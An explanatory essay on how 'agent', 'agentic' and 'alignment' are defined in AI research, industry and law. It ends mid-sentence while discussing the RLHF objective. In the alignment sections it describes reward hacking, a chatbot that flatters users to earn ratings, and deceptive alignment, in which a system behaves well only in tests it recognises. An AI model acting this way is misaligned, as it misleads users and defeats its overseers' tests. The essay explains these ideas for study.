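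This definition is very broad. Russell and Norvig admit that it covers a pocket calculator, which displays 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but they add that calling a calculator an agent wouldn't help anyone understand it. They offer the idea as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to sort everything into agents and non-agents. They also expect more of a computer agent than of an ordinary program: it should run without constant direction, keep going for a long time, adapt to change and take on goals. People can therefore cite the book for either the broad definition, which includes thermostats, or the stricter description, which many chatbots don't meet.

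In "Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice" (1995), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to clear up confusion over the term by separating a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. A program is an agent in the weak sense if it runs without someone directing each step, communicates with other agents, responds promptly to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The stronger notion adds human concepts such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Some researchers also required that an agent be able to move around a network, and others that it never knowingly communicate anything false, a requirement that no company now includes in its definition.

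Wooldridge and Jennings thought the lack of an agreed definition wasn't necessarily a problem, but they warned that unless people discussed the issue, "agent" might become a "noise term" that was widely used but unreliable. They also repeated Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses people who work on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers.

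In "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (1996), Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a definition that excludes most software. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it later senses through its actions. A payroll program is just a program under this definition, because the payslips it prints don't normally change the data it reads next month, and it does nothing between runs. A thermostat counts as an agent, because the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures a few minutes later. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result and placed the thermostat at the bottom of a range with humans at the top.

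### Two mathematical definitions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems through rewards, uses "agent" for whatever chooses the actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. The agent's task is to find the best policy:

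$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_{t}\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows the policy. The best policy collects the most total reward on average, after discounting. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps later counts for 8.1, so the agent should pass up an immediate reward of 7 to get it. If $\gamma$ is 0.8, the later reward counts for only 6.4, so the agent should take the 7.

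Benthall and Clark present the same idea as the Bellman equation, which economists also use:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right\}$$

The value $V$ of a state $s$ is the reward for the best available action $a$, plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that the action leads to. Given these values, a system can act well by looking only one step ahead.

The mathematical definition is exact, but it doesn't separate agents from other things. Benthall and Clark observe that there are many trivial ways to satisfy a Bellman equation. For example, a stone follows an optimal policy if the reward is for lying still. They also note that developers train chatbots with RLHF to score well on a measure of human approval. That makes ordinary chatbots agents by this definition, although people who sell "agentic AI" present it as something beyond chatbots.

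Zachary Kenton and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a way round this in "Discovering Agents" (2022). Roughly, they define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor can step left or right to reach some cheese. If the ice became so slippery that stepping left usually sent the mouse right, a mouse that knew this would start stepping the other way.

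To apply the definition, a researcher draws a diagram with one set of variables for what happens (the mouse's step, where it ends up, whether it eats) and another for the rules that produce each outcome. The researcher then changes one rule, such as how slippery the ice is, and checks whether the rule behind the mouse's choice changes too. A stone fails this test no matter what reward the researcher assigns to it.

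The thermostat fails this definition too. If someone wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, so that "on" cooled the room, it would keep switching on as the room got colder. But the engineer who designed it would have wired it differently for an air conditioner, so the thermostat and the engineer together pass. Similarly, an LLM's behaviour adapts during training to whatever earns reward, but afterwards it can adapt only to changes that show up in the text it reads. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on what counts as part of the system and the period over which someone observes it. That makes the definition hard to use in a law, but it suits safety research, where the worry is often that a system will find new ways to reach a goal once people block the old ones.

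### "Agentic" from psychology to AI

Botti traces "agentic" to social psychology. Albert Bandura popularised the word in *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), where it describes people who act intentionally and exercise control over their lives instead of only reacting to outside forces. Stanley Milgram had used it to mean nearly the opposite in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), his book about experiments in which volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram wrote that people enter an "agentic state" when they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. An AI company presumably wants a product that is agentic in both senses, taking initiative and obeying instructions.

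AI researchers took up the adjective "agentic" because it allows for degrees. In 2024 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, said that a model prompted once clearly isn't an agent and that a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is, with a grey zone between them. He preferred to call systems more or less agentic than to argue about which ones were true agents.

Some writers now give "agent" and "agentic" different meanings. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "traditional AI agents", which perform specific tasks based on set instructions, with "agentic AI", which plans and decides for itself. This use of "agent" is odd by the standards of the 1990s, when acting without set instructions distinguished an agent from a program. Other writers reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together, and others treat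 the two terms as synonyms.

Botti argues that "agentic AI" is mostly a buzzword for intelligent agents, and "multiagentic" a buzzword for multi-agent systems, a field that has had its own conferences and journals for decades. He fears that newcomers will reinvent solutions because they search for the new words and miss the old literature. His concern has some basis. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, began issuing protocols in 1996 so that agents from different developers could communicate, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol now addresses the same problem. But a new label seems forgivable, because the older agents needed a formal language for their messages and a programmer for each kind of task, whereas an LLM can take a new task in ordinary English.

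### Definitions by degree

Several groups have tried to say what makes one system more agentic than another. In "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues list four characteristics: operators can give the system a goal without specifying how to reach it, the system affects the world without a person in between, its designers built or trained it to achieve a particular objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. They chose these because they expected each to make harm more likely or harder to attribute to anyone.

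Later in 2023, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined "agenticness" as a measure of how well a system achieves complex goals in complex environments, adapting as needed and working "with limited direct supervision". The definition has four dimensions: goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, and independence. Bent notes that this list overlaps a good deal with the one from Chan and colleagues. However, OpenAI's definition measures success, so a system that attempts complicated tasks and fails isn't very agentic. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an incompetent system with direct access to a bank account could still be quite agentic, and it could clearly do harm.

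In "Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel characterize AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to cause changes in an environment, and generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They give each system a profile instead of a single score, which makes sense because a system can rate high on one dimension and low on another. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go brilliantly but can do nothing else, while an early chatbot could discuss almost any subject but had almost no ability to change its environment.

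Bent combines a threshold with a scale. A system must first meet three minimum requirements:

- **Environmental impact.** It takes actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and measurable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It pursues objectives through multi-step planning, and adapts its goals to circumstances instead of optimising a fixed target.
- **State awareness.** It keeps and updates a representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

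A system that passes is rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Environmental interaction ranges from a factory arm that picks up known parts to a household robot that can cook. Goal complexity ranges from an inventory system that reorganises a warehouse section to a teaching system that turns "develop critical thinking skills" into a plan for each student. Temporal coherence, the ability to keep track of things over time, ranges from a thermostat-style smart home system that remembers recent preferences to a research system that remembers which approaches failed months ago. For autonomy, a trading program that halts in unusual market conditions is rated threshold, while a drone that reroutes around obstacles and can handle a broken sensor is rated intermediate.

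Under this scheme, Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent. It rates as intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can return to its charger. For its goals, it reaches only the threshold. An LLM-based personal assistant that books travel and makes calls rates as intermediate on most measures and is weakest at learning. Bent doesn't count a simple chatbot as an agent.

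The requirements are also hard to apply, as the examples show. Bent excludes static expert systems, older programs that give advice from hand-written rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of her minimum requirements, and she says the vacuum cleaner can't improve through experience either. The vacuum cleaner also has a single cleaning objective, which looks rather like a fixed target. Deciding what counts as "meaningful" or "lasting" takes judgement too. The definition is stipulative and not yet operational, since two careful people could sort the same products differently. Bent acknowledges that the field still needs quantitative measures for the thresholds.

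Describing agency in degrees is useful because risk also comes in degrees. Benthall and Clark calculate that a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a four-step task correctly only about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). With twenty steps, the figure would be about 12%, assuming that errors are independent and nothing catches them. Good agents do catch many of their own errors, so these figures aren't forecasts. But the calculation shows why task length belongs in these definitions, and why testing an LLM on single questions gives only weak evidence of how it will perform as an agent.

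### What companies call an agent

In "Building Effective Agents" (December 2024), Anthropic divided products built from LLMs and tools into workflows and agents. The developer's code fixes the order of a workflow's steps in advance, while the LLMs in an agent "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic called both "agentic systems", so by its definitions a workflow is agentic but is not an agent.

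LangChain, a company that makes software for building such products, has a wider definition. It counts a product as an agent if it uses an LLM to "decide the control flow of an application". Control flow is the order in which a program carries out its steps. For example, a program might use an LLM to classify an email as a complaint or a sales enquiry, and then run one of two fixed procedures. LangChain's definition covers this program because the LLM determines which steps come next. Anthropic calls this pattern routing and classes it as a workflow.

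Both definitions require an LLM, which Wooldridge and Jennings's did not, but they do describe how the software works. Bent also quotes a looser definition from the news site VentureBeat, "software that can reason and perform specific business tasks using generative AI", which a chatbot that drafts invoices might satisfy. Nvidia, which sells the chips that agents run on, says agentic AI perceives, reasons, acts and learns, and McDermott's question about UNDERSTAND applies to at least two of those verbs.

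Benthall and Clark suspect that the industry's meaning is more about sales than autonomy. They define agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to a subscription, in which a product takes several steps within a company's business processes. They concede that a robot exploring the deep sea for unknown animals would need far more independence than most office software, but that isn't what anyone in the business means by "agentic AI". This is a good lexical definition of the phrase as salespeople use it, though it leaves out agents that work for a private person.

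In June 2025 the research firm Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", by analogy with greenwashing, meaning that they rebranded existing products, such as chatbots and AI assistants, without adding substantial agentic capabilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. The complaint is plausible, since a company can change a label much faster than a product. But the count depends on how "agent" is defined. A firm that sold the email router above as an agent would be describing it accurately under LangChain's definition but not under Anthropic's.

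The word became common in consumer products in 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and later added "ChatGPT agent" to its chatbot. The public definitions that came with such products mostly describe what the user gets. The Axios example of an agent that books a holiday omits policies and state, but it conveys that the software acts, which is the point that matters most for risk.

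Earlier editions of CNET's glossary defined an autonomous agent as a model with the capabilities, programming and other tools to accomplish a specific task, and gave a self-driving car as the example. They also had a separate entry for "agentive". A self-driving car fits the textbook definition of an agent, but it would meet Anthropic's and LangChain's definitions only if an LLM were driving. Researchers who study "agentic AI" often leave cars out too. In their literature review for *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) discarded 552 papers on driverless cars, drones and other physical devices.

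### Four systems under four definitions

The disagreements are easier to see with examples. The ordinary thermostat below switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The chatbot answers one question, with no tools and no memory of earlier conversations. In the fixed workflow, one LLM call summarises a customer's email, a second drafts a reply, and the program sends it, always in that order. The coding agent receives a bug report, reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the tests, and repeats this until the tests pass.

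| System | Russell and Norvig: perceives and acts | Franklin and Graesser: affects what it senses later, in pursuit of an agenda | Bent: three minimum requirements | Anthropic: an LLM directs its own process and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, barely | No. It changes the room but plans nothing | No. It has no LLM |
| Chatbot answering one question | Yes, trivially | No. Its answer doesn't change what it reads next | No. It fails all three | No. It has no tools to direct |
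| Fixed workflow | Yes | No. It resembles the payroll program | No. It sends emails, but its developer planned the steps | No, though it counts as an "agentic system" |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes. It reads the results of its own edits | Yes, if it keeps a record of its work between sessions | Yes |

Only the coding agent meets every definition. The definitions of the 1990s treat the thermostat differently from those of the 2020s, but this is mainly of historical interest because nobody is going to misjudge a thermostat's risks. The fixed workflow matters more because three of the definitions exclude it, yet it sends messages to real customers with no person checking them, and a stranger could put hidden instructions in an email to it. Someone who concluded that only "true" agents need safeguards would leave the workflow unprotected.

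### Acting for someone else

Outside computing, the most familiar agents are people who work for somebody else, such as estate agents, literary agents and travel agents. Lawyers call the person an agent works for the "principal". The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, describes agency as a relationship in which both sides agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A contract the agent signs within the agreed authority binds the principal. The agent owes the principal duties, including loyalty, reasonable care and obedience to lawful instructions.

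The legal and technical senses can each apply without the other. A messenger who accepts an offer for you in exactly the words you dictated is your agent in law but has almost no autonomy. A chess program that pursues a goal with great skill is an agent in the technical sense, though it acts on nobody's behalf in law. Benthall and Clark call the legal sense "agent-for", because the agent pursues someone else's aim.

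The Restatement currently treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, incapable of being an agent in the legal sense. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, after Air Canada denied liability for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that suggestion and ordered Air Canada to pay.

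Raji and Bashir found both senses in the 21 peer-reviewed papers they analysed. Some authors treat agentic AI as a system that pursues goals autonomously, and others as the agent of a particular principal. Some legal scholars want to borrow from agency law. In one of the papers, Anat Lior argues by analogy with the rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work. Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation, an advocacy group, has proposed separate words, "agenticity" for how capable a system is of acting alone and "agentiality" for how far the user has authorised it to represent them. The distinction is useful because a highly capable system may represent its user badly.

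The everyday use of "agent" could lead people to overlook the risk that an AI agent serves someone else's interests. Someone who hires a buyer's agent for a house can expect loyalty and may sue if the agent secretly takes money from the seller. None of the technical or commercial definitions above includes that duty of loyalty. A shopping agent could meet Anthropic's definition while steering its users towards shops that pay its developer a commission, though consumer law may forbid this in some countries.

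### How governments describe AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) at the World Economic Forum in January. The framework states that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", but it lists as common features that agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal set by a user. Its examples of actions are searching the web and creating files. It focuses on agents built on language models but notes that others follow fixed rules. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA (2026) announced an updated version on 20 May.

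The most useful part of Singapore's framework distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which the word "agentic" tends to conflate. Action-space is the range of things an agent may do. It depends mainly on the agent's tools, such as whether they let it write to a database or only read it, and whether they let it reach outside systems. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. The framework describes four levels of supervision, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes. An agent left to make its own decisions inside a sealed test environment has high autonomy and a tiny action-space. An agent that follows a detailed procedure for deleting customer records has low autonomy and a large action-space, and may well be the more dangerous of the two.

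The European Union has no legal definition of "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent, at a minimum, receives and processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. That is almost Russell and Norvig's definition. The Commission doesn't need a more precise one because the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", which the Commission considers sufficient to cover agents. Whether a company calls its product an agent therefore doesn't affect whether the Act applies.

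The legal sense reappears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). These interpret Article 50 of the Act, which requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is artificial and also on whose behalf it is acting, and the guidelines mention delegation of authority as a reason. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people other than its user should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A vague reference to an "assistant" isn't enough. Exchanges purely between machines are exempt if their output isn't meant to reach a person.

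The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026, but the guidelines aren't binding. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only from formal adoption, once every language version is ready.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has described agents for particular purposes but has not set a legal definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says that an AI agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. It uses "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms for such systems. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously.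 NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also states NIST's hope that agents will function securely on behalf of their users.

Some products would fall under one of these texts but not another. A research tool that spends twenty minutes searching the web and then writes a report fits Singapore's description, since web searching is one of the framework's examples. It may fall outside NIST's request, because it changes nothing except its own output. That limit is reasonable for a request about security, although a tool that only reads can still leak private information through the addresses it visits.

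### Does the word need a new definition?

Bent argues for redefining "agent" because confusion about the term harms the testing of agents and, eventually, policy. At one prominent AI conference, she found a paper whose "agents" were LLMs arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and another whose "agents" learned to play hide-and-seek. She notes that Whitt's terms have already appeared in writing on public policy.

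One reply to Bent is that a loose word does no harm if each paper says what it means by it. Mathematicians manage with "normal", which has dozens of unrelated meanings. The two conference papers support this reply more than they support Bent, because their abstracts make clear that one is about a medical panel and the other about a game of hide-and-seek. NIST needed only a few sentences to say which systems it was asking about. The EU's AI Act covers agents without defining the word, which counts against the claim that good policy depends on a good definition of "agent".

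Bent considers several objections to her framework, including that a stricter definition might exclude valuable research and that nobody can impose terminology on such a decentralised field. She answers that researchers can adopt the framework voluntarily, as far as it proves useful. That is sensible, but it means the framework will start out as one more definition among many. She also says her paper introduces the term "agenticness" for its scale, but OpenAI's researchers had already defined that term in 2023, with different dimensions.

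The reply assumes, though, that people define the term and that those who cite the result repeat the definition. Often neither happens. Raji and Bashir quote the accounting firm KPMG as reporting that the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Much of that growth is probably real, but vendors were also relabelling chatbots as agents in 2025. If respondents used their own definitions of "agent", some organisations may have "deployed agents" without installing anything new, and someone who reads only the headline number can't tell whether this happened.

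Bent is right that the looseness does harm, mostly outside research papers, but her more modest recommendation is a better remedy than a single new definition. Researchers and benchmark makers should specify which dimensions of agenticness they mean and to what degree. They could still choose their own definitions, and a shared checklist would let readers compare them. The list could be shorter for the public. A company that advertises an agent could say what the product can change without asking, and whose instructions it follows when the user's interests and the company's conflict.

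## Alignment, from a research problem to a general word for good behaviour

Even when we know what an agent may change and whose instructions it follows, it may not do what that person wants. Researchers call the problem of making sure that it does "alignment". In 2014 the people using the word were a small group worried about machines far more intelligent than people. Companies now also use it for a stage in making a chatbot, and glossaries use it for almost any improvement in how a chatbot behaves.

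### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem decades before it had this name, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued, against the popular view, that a machine can do more than people have put into it, since programs that played draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also warned that machines work so fast that people may understand a mistake too late to correct it. For example, a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity might go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped it.

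Wiener compared such machines to the magic in stories, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to be certain that we have given it the purpose "which we really desire".

The phrase "value alignment" was in use by 2002, when Shapiro and Shachter wrote a paper on it that few people cited, according to the LessWrong forum discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. It caught on only after 2014. In an essay that year, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, warned that a machine's utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". FHI, a research institute at Oxford, quoted the essay on its website.

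In another essay, on the website Edge, Russell described a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. It might invent incredible technologies to do this, but its decisions would still be stupid. He hoped that machines could learn what people value by watching them. A robot that sees its English owner make tea every morning should learn that the owner wants tea, without learning to want tea itself.

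It isn't clear who chose the name. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, another LessWrong discussion, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recalls that Russell suggested it to his colleagues, while another participant reports that Russell denies coining it. MIRI's drafts said "Friendly AI" in October 2014 and "aligned AI" by late November. MIRI left out the word "value", partly so that people wouldn't think teaching machines human values was the whole problem. Russell later found "value" troublesome too. He explains in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that readers took it to mean moral principles, when he meant how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He recommended "human preferences" instead.

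MIRI's first paper to use the term was its 2014 research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, so no system that existed in 2014 could qualify, however well it behaved. Soares and Fallenstein also argue that good test results are not enough. They give the example of a program that two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. This circuit would have passed a test that checked only its output. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a theory that explains why a system should keep behaving well outside the tests.

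### An example with star ratings

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on star ratings, and 100 users ask it about their plans to open bakeries, all of which would lose money. If the chatbot tells them so, 40 users give the answer five stars and 60 give it three, an average of 3.8. If it praises the plans, 90 users give the answer five stars and the other 10, who had doubts, give it two, an average of 4.7. Training for higher ratings therefore makes praise more likely.

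Now suppose that 70 of the flattered users go ahead and lose £20,000 each, while only 10 of the users who got the accurate answer do the same. The flattered users lose £1.4 million in total, and the others lose £200,000. The accurate answer leaves users much better off financially, even though they rate it lower.

The system is working as designed. The company wanted good advice and used ratings as a stand-in, but users rate the advice before they find out whether it was any good. If they waited a year, and the 70 whose bakeries failed gave one star while the other 30 still gave five, praise would average only 2.2 stars and training would discourage it.

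A more capable chatbot could do more damage, because it might learn which compliments each user finds most convincing, raise its average rating to 4.9, and persuade more people to open bakeries. By contrast, more ability would fix a chatbot that gives bad advice because it can't add up costs. Much of the disagreement about definitions is over whether both chatbots are "misaligned".

### Trying to do what the operator wants

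Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, used "alignment" only for problems with a system's aims. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI, A, aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant trying as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned. It is also aligned if it buys apples because it thinks H likes them, even though H prefers oranges. Teaching it about H's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

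In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment". He had originally treated the problem as part of what he called "AI control", a phrase he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Control differs slightly from alignment. Locking an AI in a secure box would help to control it but wouldn't align it, because the box wouldn't change what the AI was trying to do.

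By this definition, the chatbot that can't add up is aligned. The flattering chatbot is harder to judge. It is misaligned if it is trying to collect stars, but aligned and bad at its job if it is trying to help and wrongly assumes that users want encouragement. Its replies could be the same in both cases. One way to tell the cases apart would be to find users who sincerely ask for criticism but tend to give low ratings when they get it. A chatbot trying to help would criticise their plans, while one trying to collect stars would keep praising them.

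Christiano concedes that his definition is "extremely imprecise", because it is unclear what "trying" means for an AI. It can't simply mean doing whatever the AI's developers trained it to do, since evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to reproduce as much as possible. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". The definition is still clearly useful in practice for separating failures that more ability would fix from failures that more ability might make worse.

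### Six things to align with

"What H wants" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part, how to get an AI to follow any given principle reliably, and a normative part, what that principle should be. Gabriel considers six possible targets, and the bakery chatbot does well on some and badly on others.

| Target | The AI does what... | Is it aligned if it praises the bad plan? |
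|---|---|---|
| Instructions | I instruct it to do | Yes, if the user only typed "comment on my plan" |
| Expressed intentions | I intend it to do | No. The user was trying to find out whether the bakery would pay |
| Revealed preferences | my behaviour shows that I prefer | Yes. Users give praise more stars |
| Informed preferences | I would want if I were rational and informed | No. Someone who knew the figures would want the warning |
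| Interest or well-being | is objectively best for me | No. The user may lose £20,000 |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines this | No, if the values include honesty |

Gabriel finds problems with every target. An AI that follows instructions literally may repeat the mistake of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI trained to maximise its score circled collecting points and never finished the race. Using revealed preferences avoids the need for instructions, but people choose things that harm them, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little. Someone with full information may still want to hurt others. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal.

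Gabriel favours values, or more exactly principles that combine some user direction with limits on what the AI may do. He argues that the task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose these principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical part first and add the values afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total happiness. It is less obvious how to use it to teach respect for rights, which rule out some actions however large the benefit. If he is right, a developer's choice of training method already makes some moral theories easier to implement than others.

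The stars in the bakery example are close to revealed preferences, which Gabriel considers one of the weaker targets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that existing alignment methods rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. It also reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough.

### Outer and inner alignment

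A company that knows exactly what it wants can still fail in two ways. The training goal it writes down may not match its intention, or the trained system may not pursue that goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser, because it searches for settings of the network that score well on what they call the base objective. The network it produces may be an optimiser too, with its own objective, the mesa-objective (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*). Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective,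 and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

To show how the inner gap can arise, they imagine training an agent to find the door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Two objectives then fit the training equally well:

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reaches a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it reaches something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

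The two scores are the same in every training maze, so training can't favour one over the other. In a later maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent that learned $O_{\text{base}}$ goes to the door, while one that learned $O_{\text{alt}}$ goes to the chair. The second agent is "pseudo-aligned". It is still skilled at mazes, but uses that skill to reach the wrong object.

The flattering bakery chatbot is an outer failure because the company rewarded stars and the chatbot learned to earn them. Suppose the company instead has accountants rate the answers, and they give high ratings only to accurate ones. If every plan in the training set is bad, the chatbot might learn to criticise plans rather than assess them. It would do well in training but then discourage a user who has a good plan for a bakery. This is an inner failure. Including some good plans in the training set might prevent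 it, but better accountants wouldn't.

The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a system has learned an objective of its own but understands what training rewards, and scores well because doing so serves that objective. It would therefore behave well in any test it recognised as a test. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly argued in 2014 that systems smarter than people would by default have incentives to deceive their operators.

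These definitions apply only if the network searches for ways to meet an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because its designer optimised for that, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, and many neural networks may be like bottle caps. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which nobody can determine from its answers. People now use "inner misalignment" more loosely, for any case where a system seems to have learned the wrong lesson from a reasonable training goal.

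### Helpful, honest and harmless

Until about 2020, most of this work concerned systems that didn't exist. LLMs gave researchers something to experiment on, and that changed the definition. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers chose these words because they are memorable and seem to capture most of what people want from an AI.

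The criteria require a helpful AI to ask for missing details and redirect a badly conceived request. An honest one must be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and not just imitate a humble expert. A harmless one must refuse to help build a bomb. But the definition no longer separates aims from ability. The chatbot that can't add is neither helpful nor accurate, so it now counts as badly aligned, although Christiano would have called it aligned.

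Askell and colleagues discuss the older meaning in an appendix, where they describe alignment as how much two agents' rankings of outcomes overlap. They argue that an AI that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group would probably be highly aligned with it in this sense too. They leave open how to measure the overlap, and the choice of measure matters. Suppose a user prefers accurate advice to praise and praise to no answer, while the chatbot ranks praise first, accurate advice second and no answer last. They agree on two of the three possible comparisons, which sounds fairly well aligned, but the user could still lose £20,000 because the chatbot prefers praise to accurate advice.

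The appendix also lists questions the definition leaves open, including whom the AI should be aligned with and how to combine the wishes of several people. Askell and colleagues think it very likely that no AI can be maximally aligned with two different people, because people want conflicting things. They considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", for an AI that responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended, but treated it as a likely consequence of the other three. Including it would have drawn attention to whether people can correct the system.

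Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), calls its definition of an aligned assistant pragmatic and acknowledges a general concern that the techniques make models aligned only "on the surface". So the researchers who popularised the three-word definition knew what it might miss.

### Alignment as a training step

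In the same period OpenAI turned alignment into a procedure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, which predicted text well but often ignored instructions, into a set of models called InstructGPT. They remark that the definition of alignment "has historically been a vague and confusing topic". They take their general aim from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which is about how to create agents that act in accordance with the user's intentions, but in practice they use "helpful, honest and harmless".

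They hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked sets of between four and nine answers, for some 33,000 prompts in all, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted the LLM to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

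This RLHF objective has three parts. In the first, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over customers' prompts and the model's answers to them.

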